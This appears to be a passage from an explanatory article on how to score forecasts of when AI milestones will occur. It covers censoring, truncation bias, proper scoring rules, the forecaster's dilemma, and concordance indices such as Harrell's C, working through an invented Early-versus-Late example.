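# Scoring forecasts of when AI milestones will happen, before all of them have happened

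## Forecasting a date and scoring it before everything has happened

A timing forecast is a statement about when an event will happen. Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern milestones, meaning the first time an AI system reaches a capability, completes a task or causes a certain kind of incident. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish many of these forecasts, and people who plan policy or investments want to know whose to trust. Scoring is the usual way to find out. A scorer compares each forecast with what happened, turns the comparison into a number, and averages the numbers over many forecasts.

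Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for tomorrow's rain, since every outcome is known by the day after tomorrow. AI milestones are harder because, on any scoring date, many have not happened yet and some may never happen. Some milestones are also much further away than others, so a one-year miss can be a large error or a very small one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the infrastructure for such forecasting immature and list the lack of resolved forecasts as the first reason.

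### From a single date to a full curve

The simplest timing forecast is a single date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its panel gives even odds that by 2030 an AI model will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Stating the odds matters because a date alone could be the forecaster's median (the event is as likely to come before it as after), mean, or most likely date. These can be far apart, since the late side usually has a long tail.

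A forecaster can show some of the spread in a forecast by naming percentiles, such as the years by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. In a ladder, the dates are fixed and the forecaster gives a probability for each. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, which is one rung of a ladder. The fullest form is the whole curve F(s), the forecaster's probability that the milestone happens within time s.

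The shorter forms can be read directly off the curve. The median is the time at which F reaches 0.5, and a rung of the ladder is the value of F at a given time, such as ten years. Going from a shorter form to the curve requires an assumption about the curve's shape. The simplest is the exponential curve, F(s) = 1 − 2^(−s/m), where m is the median. Under it, each further stretch of length m halves the chance that the milestone is still outstanding. If a forecaster says only "four years", that gives the median, and every other figure depends on the assumed shape. The exponential curve gives a ladder of 16% within one year, 41% within three, 58% within five and 82% within ten. The 25th percentile is 1.7 years, the 75th is 8 years and the mean is 5.8 years. The most likely single moment is right now, which hardly anyone who says "four years" has in mind.

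Collecting more points from each forecaster makes the result depend less on the assumed shape of the curve, but doesn't remove that dependence. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected three year-and-probability pairs per question from each respondent and fitted a gamma curve, a family with two adjustable parameters that includes the exponential as a special case. A curve with two parameters generally can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that pass through all three points barely changed the survey's aggregate result, so the flaw is minor for the survey. It matters more for scoring individuals, because an error that averages out over a thousand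 respondents still fully affects the score of the person whose curve it distorts.

### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

Real forecasters give widely different curves depending on whether they are asked for percentiles or a ladder. A perfectly consistent forecaster would give the same curve either way, because both are sets of points on it.

The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all with recent papers at leading AI venues. One of its milestones was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues split respondents at random. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities), and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). In the fitted curves,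 the chance reached 50% at 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and at 34 years for the fixed-years group.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. In Adamczewski's tabulation, respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Respondents asked for the probability at given numbers of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The wordings were assigned at random, so a difference in who answered is not a plausible explanation either.

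Earlier rounds had the same pattern. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported that wording affected the answers to all their prediction questions in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that timelines in a 2019 survey were 57% shorter when the questions fixed the probabilities. Nobody knows which wording gets more accurate answers, and the survey's researchers usually average the two.

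This complicates scoring because published AI forecasts come in many forms. A comparison between one person's median date and another's probabilities for a series of dates may partly reflect the different questions they answered. In 2023, the wording changed the median by a factor of two, which is as large as many of the disagreements that scoring is supposed to settle.

### The scoring date and what stays unknown

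The scoring date is the day on which a scorer compares forecasts with what has happened so far, and τ is the time from the forecast to that date. For example, in October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

A milestone that has not happened by the scoring date τ is unresolved. Statisticians call such an outcome right-censored, because the scorer knows only that the true time t is later than τ, if the milestone happens at all. Unresolved milestones can make up most of a small record. In early September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had verdicts on 5 of its 11 forecasts and left the other 6 out of its hit rate. Leaving out unresolved milestones favours forecasters who name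 early dates.

It also discards information. If a milestone hasn't happened by year 3, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance of happening within two years has done badly on that claim, whatever happens later. In general, every rung of a ladder up to τ has a definite answer for every milestone, while rungs beyond τ have one only for milestones that have already happened.

Most statistical methods for censoring come from medicine, where patients join a trial at different times, move away, or stop coming to appointments. Each patient therefore has a different cut-off, and patients may leave for reasons related to how ill they are, so medical methods often need a model of drop-out as well as a model of survival. AI milestones seldom require a drop-out model, because the scorer can check all of them on the same day if the definitions are clear and the evidence is public.

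Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out the theory for this simpler case, with weather and floods in mind. One of their data sets contains forecasts of when a river will pass a flood level, with a horizon of seven days. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions when forecasts were issued, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the week. That is heavier censoring than in many AI records, and the scores still work. People make AI forecasts on different days, so a forecast from January 2025 and one from January 2026 that are both scored in December 2026 can have quite different values of τ, but each τ is known and does not depend on the outcome.

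### Events that may never happen

Some milestones may never happen, and a forecaster should be able to put a probability on that. The standard way to do this is to let the event time T be infinite. The curve F(s) then levels off below 1, and the gap between that level and 1 is the probability that the milestone never happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a question with this structure. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a comparable cost). The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave dates on the condition that this happens, and the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and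 60% by 2065. These products are only illustrative, because they combine separate medians over many experts, but they show how easily the two kinds of date get mixed up. The median date is 2050 if the event happens this century, but the unconditional median is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

A few answers of "never" can greatly distort a mean. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues coded these answers as 100,000,000 years and reported that their own analysis was insensitive to that choice, but a plain average is sensitive to it. For the number of years until high-level machine intelligence is 90% likely, the median answer was 50 and the mean was about 457,000. Roughly one "never" in 220 answers is enough to produce that mean.

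Means have a deeper problem, even when every event is sure to happen eventually. Two forecasts can be identical up to τ but have very different means because they differ after it, and no observation up to τ can tell them apart. Taggart and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no score computed at a fixed date can make the honest mean a forecaster's uniquely best report. Medians and other percentiles avoid this problem, as long as the scorer treats all dates beyond τ alike. "Never" needs no special treatment, because at the scoring date an event that will happen in forty years and one that will never happen are both unresolved.

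### What makes a score proper

Some natural-looking scores pay forecasters to misreport. A die is enough to see it. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a six is 1/6, and has to report a probability p. Let the penalty be the plain distance between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a six and 0 for anything else. The forecaster then expects a penalty of

(1/6)(1 − p) + (5/6)p = 1/6 + (2/3)p,

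which is smallest at p = 0. Honesty costs 0.278 on average. Announcing that sixes never come up costs 0.167.

Now square the distance. The expected penalty becomes

(1/6)(1 − p)² + (5/6)p² = 5/36 + (p − 1/6)²,

and this is smallest at p = 1/6, where it equals 0.139. Any other report does worse.

A score is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. For whole curves, let S(G, t) be the penalty for reporting G when the event happens at time t. The score is proper if someone who believes F expects S(F, T) to be no larger than S(G, T) for every alternative G, where T is the unknown time of the event. The squared penalty on the die is strictly proper, but the plain distance is not proper.

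The same problem occurs with dates. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 product failures and gave two forecasters identical information about each. One reported the correct distribution for the time to failure, while the other assumed that the unknown part of the wait would average half its true mean length. The second forecaster ranked first under an improper score, which credits a forecaster with the probability density they gave to the actual time of failure, but the correct forecaster ranked first under two strictly proper scores. With 10,000 cases, the wrong ranking was not due to chance, and a larger sample would only have made it look more certain.

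Propriety holds in expectation, so it does not guarantee that the better forecaster will get the better score on any particular set of five milestones. A score that is proper with complete data may also no longer be proper when some outcomes are unresolved.

### One year at two distances

Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone in six months and it takes eighteen, while another expects a milestone in twenty years and it takes twenty-one. Both forecasts were a year off, but the first milestone took three times as long as expected, while most people would call the second forecast very good. If each forecast is an exponential curve with its median at the expected date, the first forecaster had put 87.5% on the milestone happening before it did. For the second forecaster, the extra year raises the cumulative probability from 50% to 51.7%.

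AI forecasts routinely cover both near and distant dates. In the 2023 survey, most of the 39 specific tasks had medians within ten years, while the median for the full automation of all occupations was 2116, or 93 years away. A 10% error on the 93-year forecast is longer than the expected wait for most of the tasks. If a scorer adds up errors in years, the distant questions almost entirely determine the ranking. Relative errors and logarithms of time reduce that effect but have their own drawbacks. The milestones with the largest potential errors are mostly still unresolved on the scoring date, so a scorer has to handle scale and censoring together.

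### Early and Late

A small invented data set shows how each score behaves. Two forecasters, Early and Late, forecast five milestones at year 0, and a scorer compares them at year 3, so τ = 3. Three of the milestones have happened by then. Every forecast is exponential, F(s) = 1 − 2^(−s/median), so its median fully specifies it. The last two columns give F(3), the probability each forecaster gave to the milestone happening by the scoring date.

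| Milestone | Time of event (years) | Early's median | Late's median | Early's F(3) | Late's F(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 65% |
| C | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 65% | 41% |
| D | unresolved at 3 | 2 | 8 | 65% | 23% |
| E | unresolved at 3 | 4 | 16 | 41% | 12% |

The example uses an exponential distribution for convenience. It poorly describes a milestone that clearly needs years of work first, because its density is highest at the start. But both forecasters use it, so any difference between their scores comes from their medians. Both also treat every milestone as certain to happen eventually, since the cumulative probability rises to 1. By the scoring date, D had not happened. Early's median for it had passed a year earlier, and Late's was still five years away. D's row would look the same on that date whether D happened the following week,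 in year 8, or never.

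## Why scoring only resolved milestones favours early dates

The easiest way to handle milestones D and E is to leave them out and score only A, B and C, whose dates are settled. A forecaster's error on each milestone is the distance between their median and the true time. Early is off by 0, 0.5 and 0.5 years, which averages 0.33. Late is off by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 years, which averages 0.83, so Early looks more than twice as good on these three milestones.

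Dropping D discards Early's worst forecast. Early gave D a 65% chance of happening by year 3, Late gave it 23%, and it didn't happen. The same bias would affect a larger data set, because scoring only resolved milestones selects them by how soon they happened, which is what the forecasts are about.

Suppose the time to each of 1,000 milestones follows the same exponential distribution, with a median of four years, and a forecaster who knows this predicts "four years" for every one. By year 3, about 405 milestones have happened. Scoring only those makes the forecaster look too late every time, because they all happened before year 4. Their median time is 1.3 years, so a rival who predicted "1.3 years" for every milestone would be too early for half of them and too late for the other half, and would look unbiased. But if the true median were 1.3 years, about 800 milestones would have happened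 by year 3, not 405.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation. Unlike censored cases, truncated cases are missing from the data. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March appears in the data only if they died within 16 days. For symptoms that began on 31 March, the limit is 5 days. The average time to death therefore looks shorter for later patients even if the disease hasn't changed.

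The same problem arises with AI forecasts. Last year's forecasts have had less time to resolve than those from three years ago, so the ones that have resolved show shorter waits. A scorer who compared the two groups could mistake this for faster progress. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* adds that the bias is worse while case numbers are growing quickly, because more of the cases are recent. Growth in the number of AI forecasts would worsen the bias in the same way.

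### The best dishonest report

A forecaster who knows that only resolved milestones will count can work out exactly how to exploit the rule. With F as the forecaster's belief, G as the report and S as a proper score, the expected penalty is

F(τ) × E[S(G, T) | T ≤ τ].

The first factor is the forecaster's own probability that the milestone will count at all, and the report can't change it. The second is the expected score given that the event happens by τ. Since S is proper, the best report is whatever the forecaster would honestly believe if told that the event will happen by τ:

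G(s) = F(s)/F(τ) for s up to τ, and 1 after that.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) states the general rule that if a scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the believed density times that weight, rescaled to add up to one. Scoring only resolved milestones sets the weight to 1 up to the scoring date and 0 after it.

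The same reasoning applies to single dates. As Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains, a forecaster who wants a small absolute error should report the median. When only resolved milestones count, that becomes the median of F(s)/F(τ). For Late, the reports would change like this:

| Milestone | Late's honest median (years) | Late's best report if only resolved milestones count |
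|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 1.13 |
| C | 4 | 1.31 |
| D | 8 | 1.40 |
| E | 16 | 1.45 |

Late thinks E is sixteen times as far away as A, but would report a time less than twice as long. Even a forecaster who expected a milestone in a century would do best to report 1.49 years. The reports cluster near 1.5 because a very long exponential curve is almost straight over its first three years, so its truncated median is about half of τ. With these reports, Late's average error on A, B and C falls from 0.83 to 0.63, even though Late's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

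Dividing by F(τ) also removes what most readers want to know, which is how likely the milestone is to happen by τ. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of a milestone within three years at 5% and 95%. If their curves have the same shape up to year 3, dividing by F(3) makes their forecasts identical. Similarly, Seaman and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, truncated data cannot show what share of cases lies beyond the cut-off.

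A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this bias if the scorer applies it only to resolved cases. When Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 product failures, scoring this way ranked a forecaster who systematically expected failures too soon above the one with the correct distribution.

### Keeping the unresolved milestones in

One fix is to score all five milestones but cap every forecast and outcome at year 3. A median forecast of 8 years then becomes "3 or later", as does the outcome for a milestone that hasn't happened yet.

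| Milestone | Capped outcome | Early's capped median | Early's error | Late's capped median | Late's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.40 | | 0.30 |

Capping the error puts Late in the lead. It also removes Late's incentive to shorten its dates dishonestly, since the shortened dates would have an average error of 1.01, against 0.30 for the honest ones. Taggart and colleagues prove that the capped error rewards honest medians, as far as data up to τ allow.

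The scorer needs to cap both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the scorer capped only the outcomes, Late's forecast of 16 years for E would count as a 13-year error, although E may well take 16 years. Late's average error would be 4.1 and Early's 0.6, so the preference for early dates would return and be worse than before.

The new ranking depends on D alone. If D had happened in year 2, Early would have led by 0.20 to 0.50.

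### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only resolved milestones is one case of a wider problem that Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. People tend to check forecasts after something dramatic has happened, such as a financial crash or an earthquake. If nobody checks them at other times, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and a careful forecaster has to choose between being honest and looking good.

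A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. Each outcome was partly predictable and partly noise. The perfect forecaster reported the predictable part, while the "extremist" always added 2.5 to it, even though the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

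The dilemma arises even without a formal score. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that someone who predicts a financial crisis goes unnoticed while the economy does well, and gets interviews and book sales when a crisis comes. Similarly, when a new AI capability arrives, people look for whoever predicted it, but a milestone's failure to arrive on a given day is rarely news.

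Scoring only resolved milestones does less harm when the events are more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster won even on the selected cases. AI milestones seem to be among the less predictable events. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI with what had happened by 2023, and found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks experts expected AI to achieve soonest and those it did.

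Lerch and colleagues and Tichy both recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. Tichy's example is a supermarket that forecasts the sales of thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, even if the forecasts are perfect, because nobody predicts negative sales. Likewise, if a milestone arrives the day after the forecasts are made, every forecast date will have been too late. But if the shop takes all the items with a forecast of about five sales, their average sales should be close to five. For milestones, a scorer can take all those that a forecaster gave a 30% chance of happening by now and check whether about 30% of them have happened.

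### Comparing expected and observed counts

In 2021, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, had 41 questions that asked for the date of an AI development, and 7 had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd had predicted, and five of those six came before the crowd's 25th percentile. These forecasts are from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answers became obvious. Scored alone, the seven resolved questions make AI progress look much faster than the crowd expected.

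But most of the 41 questions had long horizons, so the first few to resolve were bound to be mostly ones that came early. A fairer check includes all the questions and groups them by the chance the crowd had given each of resolving by the date of the check.

| Crowd's chance of resolving by then | Questions | Number expected | Number resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
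| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

The first row is hard to interpret because the data contained only quartiles, so "under 25%" could mean 20% or 0.1%. In the other three rows, the crowd expected between 5.75 and 8.5 of the 11 questions to resolve, and 4 did. If anything, the crowd had expected slightly too much progress, whereas the resolved questions alone suggested it had expected too little.

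This is weak evidence too. Commenters argued that one of the five questions in the last row should already have resolved. If each of the five had a 75% chance of resolving, independently of the others, two or fewer would resolve about 10% of the time, which is mildly surprising. Three or fewer would resolve 37% of the time, which isn't surprising. So whether the result is surprising depends largely on the disputed question. Overdue questions were a wider problem on the site. One person who had written many of the AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, and 18 months later had not. If an event has happened but its question is still open, it is counted as not having happened. AI milestones also tend to arrive together, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be if the questions were independent.

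For full curves, the expected count is the sum of F(τ) over the milestones. Early expected 3.6 of the five invented milestones by year 3, Late expected 2.3, and 3 happened, so the count barely separates them. It is a check for bias but a poor way to rank forecasters, because someone who gave 60% to all five would have matched the count exactly without knowing which three would happen.

A lopsided tally can still be informative. When Alexander graded the 2022 survey, nine of its 32 milestones had come earlier than the experts' median date. None could have come late, because the earliest median date, 2024, had not yet passed. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If none of the 32 had more than a 10% chance of arriving by then, the experts would have expected about three at most to arrive.

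Even that comparison needs care, because three of the nine milestones had already happened before the survey and therefore test what the experts knew more than what they could foresee. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey ended, achieved five of the other six, so those five early arrivals largely reflect a single unexpected release.

### Back-tests with only one possible answer

A related bias affects tests of language models as forecasters. Waiting for new questions to resolve takes months or years, so researchers often back-test instead. They restrict the model to information from before some past date and ask it questions that have resolved since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a visitor from 2035 asking you whether humans will find alien life before 2040. You can safely say yes, because if the answer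 were no, the visitor couldn't know it yet.

A back-test data set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The question could not resolve "no" until 2036, so it could be in the data set only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. Sometimes the only possible answer is "no". If a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

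One remedy is to keep a question only if the scorer could have confirmed the answer by now, whichever answer is correct. For a question of the form "Will this happen by a given date?", the date must have passed. This rule excludes some questions in a field that already has too few.

Dates alone don't solve the problem if someone writes the questions afterwards from news reports, because news covers things that happened far more than things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that on one news-based data set, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right by using shortcuts in the questions. A list of AI milestones compiled from announcements would have a similar slant, and a forecaster who said "soon" to all of them would do very well. Paleka and colleagues don't show that such shortcuts raised any model's score, and if all models exploited them equally,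 the ranking would stay the same.

### Reviewing forecasts before the deadline

People who make annual predictions often review them partway through the year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation group METR, published forecasts for ten tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she reviewed all ten forecasts on the same blog and concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

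A review in August can find forecasts that were too slow, but none that were too fast. If AI has already done a task from the 20% list, the forecast looks too cautious. But a task from the 80% list that AI hasn't done can't yet be counted as a miss, because AI still has until 31 December.

Cotra's probabilities imply an expected count of five completed tasks out of ten by the end of the year. She gave no probabilities for 13 August, the date of her review, which was 60% of the way to the deadline, so the expected count for that day depends on how we assume the probabilities grew over the year. If an unfinished task's chance of being completed was the same every day, an 80% chance by the end of the year means 62% by 13 August, and a 20% chance means 13%. The expected count across all ten tasks is then 3.7. If the probabilities instead grew in a straight line, it is 3.0.

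Cotra judged that AI had clearly done two of the tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel. She called a publishable mathematics paper ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit", and wasn't sure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. The total is between two and five, which is about what her January forecasts implied. The count doesn't reflect how close the remaining tasks looked, which Cotra was also judging, but it gives little support to the claim that progress was 30–50% faster than forecast.

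Forecasts of a record have the same asymmetry, because a record can only go up. METR estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. A month later, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast had been much too conservative, although the central estimate was only half of it. She was arguing from the trend, with ten months still to go, and may well have been right. But no result in February could have shown that 24 hours was too high, because the record could still rise before the end of the year.

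Todd's October 2026 comparison mixes forecasts whose deadlines had passed with forecasts that could so far only be proved too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July, so that forecast was already known to be too low. Todd thought his own median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies' revenue might prove too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. This selection doesn't explain everything, though. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters had also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. That deadline had passed, so the forecast could just as easily have proved too high.

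## Concordance: scoring the order of milestones

Concordance is the share of pairs of milestones that a forecaster put in the right order. Unresolved milestones can stay in the data without anyone guessing their dates. For example, the date of milestone D is still unknown by year 3, but we already know that it will come after A, B and C.

The statistician Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed the standard version, Harrell's concordance index or C-index, in 1982. The formula is

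(correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / comparable pairs.

A pair is comparable if the scorer can tell which milestone came first. Two resolved milestones are comparable, as are a resolved milestone and one that was still outstanding when the first happened, but two unresolved milestones are not. If the forecasts were made at different times, a resolved and an unresolved milestone can't always be compared. For example, if one milestone happened two years after its forecast, and the other is still outstanding one year after its forecast, the second could still have the shorter wait.

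The five invented milestones make ten pairs, and all of them are comparable except D and E. Late's medians are in the same order as the events, so Late scores 9/9 = 1. Early orders eight pairs correctly but gives C and D the same median of two years. C happened and D didn't, so the tie earns half a point and Early scores 8.5/9 = 0.94.

Some scorers treat ties differently. If ties earned nothing, Early would score 8/9 (0.89), and if the scorer dropped the tied pair, Early would score 8/8 and match Late. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) shows that software packages can give different values for nominally the same index, partly because of ties. Events can also tie. ChatGPT achieved five survey milestones at once, and under the simplest rule, none of the ten pairs among them would count.

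### What the number means

A score of 1 means every comparable pair is in the right order. Ordering milestones randomly scores 0.5 on average. Giving every milestone the same date also scores 0.5 if ties earn half a point.

Even a forecaster whose curves are exactly right shouldn't expect to score 1. If two milestones have exponential curves with medians of two and four years, the one with the two-year median comes first only two-thirds of the time. If Late's curves were exactly right and the five milestones were independent, Late's expected score after all five had happened would be 0.78. Late's perfect score at year 3 is therefore partly luck, and its lead over Early comes from a single tied pair.

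The score also doesn't measure how accurate the dates are. If Late had forecast dates ten times as far away, with medians from 10 to 160 years, Late would still score 1. Under those forecasts, the expected number of milestones reached by year 3 would be about 0.4 out of five, but three were reached.

Scores also depend on which milestones are on the list. Almost anyone can correctly order a milestone expected next year and one expected next century, but if ten milestones are all likely to arrive within the same few months, their order is mostly luck. According to Statistics Views' *Lay abstract for Statistics in Medicine article*, medical data contain many pairs of patients with nearly equal risks, so even very useful models may not reach a high concordance. A score of 0.7 on a list of closely spaced milestones may therefore reflect more skill than 0.9 on a list of widely spaced ones.

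### The score changes as milestones resolve

At year 1, only A has happened. Four pairs are comparable, and Early and Late both score 1. At year 2, seven pairs are comparable, and both forecasts still score 1. Their scores first differ when C happens. After year 3, the final scores depend on whether D or E comes first. If D does, Early will end on 0.95 and Late on 1. If E does, Early will end on 0.85 and Late on 0.90.

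On a longer list, the early scores mostly measure whether the forecaster knew which milestones would come soon. Suppose 9 of 32 milestones have happened, all on different days. Of the 496 pairs, 243 are comparable, and 207 of those consist of one milestone that has happened and one that hasn't. The score doesn't measure whether the forecaster put the other 23 in the right order.

The index also depends on how long each case has been followed, when that varies. *Evaluating Survival Models*, a guide to the Python library scikit-survival, simulates 1,000 cases with varying follow-up. Harrell's index starts to overstate performance, compared with its value on complete data, when about 49% of the cases are unresolved.

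Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On the C-Statistics for Evaluating Overall Adequacy of Risk Prediction Procedures*, propose a corrected index that has a fixed cut-off time and gives extra weight to pairs that short follow-up would usually hide. Suppose half of the forecasts are three years old and half are one year old. Only the older half can show a two-year wait, so a pair whose first event came after two years can be scored only if both forecasts are from that half, which is true of a quarter of pairs. Each such pair therefore counts four times, while pairs settled within the first year count once.

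Early and Late made all their forecasts on the same day, so every pair has the same weight and Uno's index equals Harrell's. The correction removes the effect of uneven follow-up, but it can't determine the order of D and E. It also becomes unstable if the cut-off is too late. Uno and colleagues tried it on 3,087 people in the Framingham Heart Study, most of them followed for 10 to 13 years. The results were close to Harrell's index of 0.75 with cut-offs of 8, 10 and 12 years, but the standard error was much larger with a cut-off of 14 years.

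### When curves cross

Harrell's index ranks milestones by a single number each, but a full forecast is a curve of probability over time, and two curves can cross. Suppose a laboratory is about to try a new method on milestone X. A forecaster gives X a 40% chance within one year but only 50% within five, because there is no good alternative if the method fails. Milestone Y requires steady engineering, and the forecaster gives it a 10% chance within one year and 90% within five. X ranks first by the one-year probabilities, but Y ranks first by the five-year probabilities.

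In 2005, Antolini and colleagues proposed a version that avoids this choice. When the first of two milestones happens, the scorer reads both curves at that moment. The pair counts as correct if the forecaster had given that milestone the higher probability of having happened by then. Exponential curves never cross, so Early and Late still score 0.94 and 1. Sierra and colleagues point out that this version does not correct for uneven follow-up.

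With several versions of concordance available, people can pick the one that makes their own method look best. Sierra and colleagues repeat an earlier warning about this practice, which they call "C-hacking".

### Honest forecasts can score worse

None of these three versions is proper in general. In *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) prove this for predicted probabilities that an event happens by a fixed date.

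Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that each of two independent milestones, A and B, happens within three years. A has a 60% chance, all of it in year 1. B has a 70% chance, all of it in year 3. An honest forecaster gives B the higher probability. But A comes first whenever it happens in time, which has a 60% chance. B comes first only if it happens and A doesn't, which has a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance. In the other 12% of cases neither happens in time and the pair doesn't count. So ranking them by the honest probabilities gives the right order in 28/88 = 32% of the cases that count, and the reverse ranking gives the right order in 68%.

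The reverse ranking would be correct if the question were which milestone will come first. Concordance goes wrong here because it grades three-year probabilities by the order of events. Blanche and colleagues give an example in which every case has the same true risk by the deadline, but a marker determines how that risk is spread over time. The true risks score 50%, while a model that uses the marker and gets the risks wrong scores 61.9%. This can't happen if the same milestone is always the likelier of the two to happen next, as with exponential curves, but nobody can fully check that condition in practice.

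Blanche and colleagues recommend counting only pairs in which one event happened by the deadline and the other didn't. Scoring a ranking on those pairs gives the area under the curve, or AUC, at that date. With this method, the honest ranking in the three-year example is right in 28 of 46 cases. At year 3, Early's AUC is 5.5/6 = 0.92 and Late's is 1.

AUC can reward a forecaster for ranking a fixed list of related events dishonestly. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives an example with four events. There is a 1/2 chance that only the first two happen, a 7/16 chance that only the third does, and a 1/16 chance that only the fourth does. Ranking them honestly, by probability, gives an expected AUC of 31/48, but moving the third event to the top raises it to 33/48. The move raises AUC by 2/3 when the third event happens and lowers it by 1/2 when the first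 two do.

Byrne calls the example "rather contrived". *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that the problem can arise only if there are at least four events and they are not independent. AI milestones are often numerous, and they are often dependent because one model release can achieve several of them, so the incentive could exist in a real contest. It is probably small, and exploiting it would require a detailed view of how the milestones are related.

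### A forecast that is right whichever comes first

Antolini's version fails in a stranger way. The proof in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two kinds of event. One kind can happen only in years 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the other only in years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with each permitted year equally likely.

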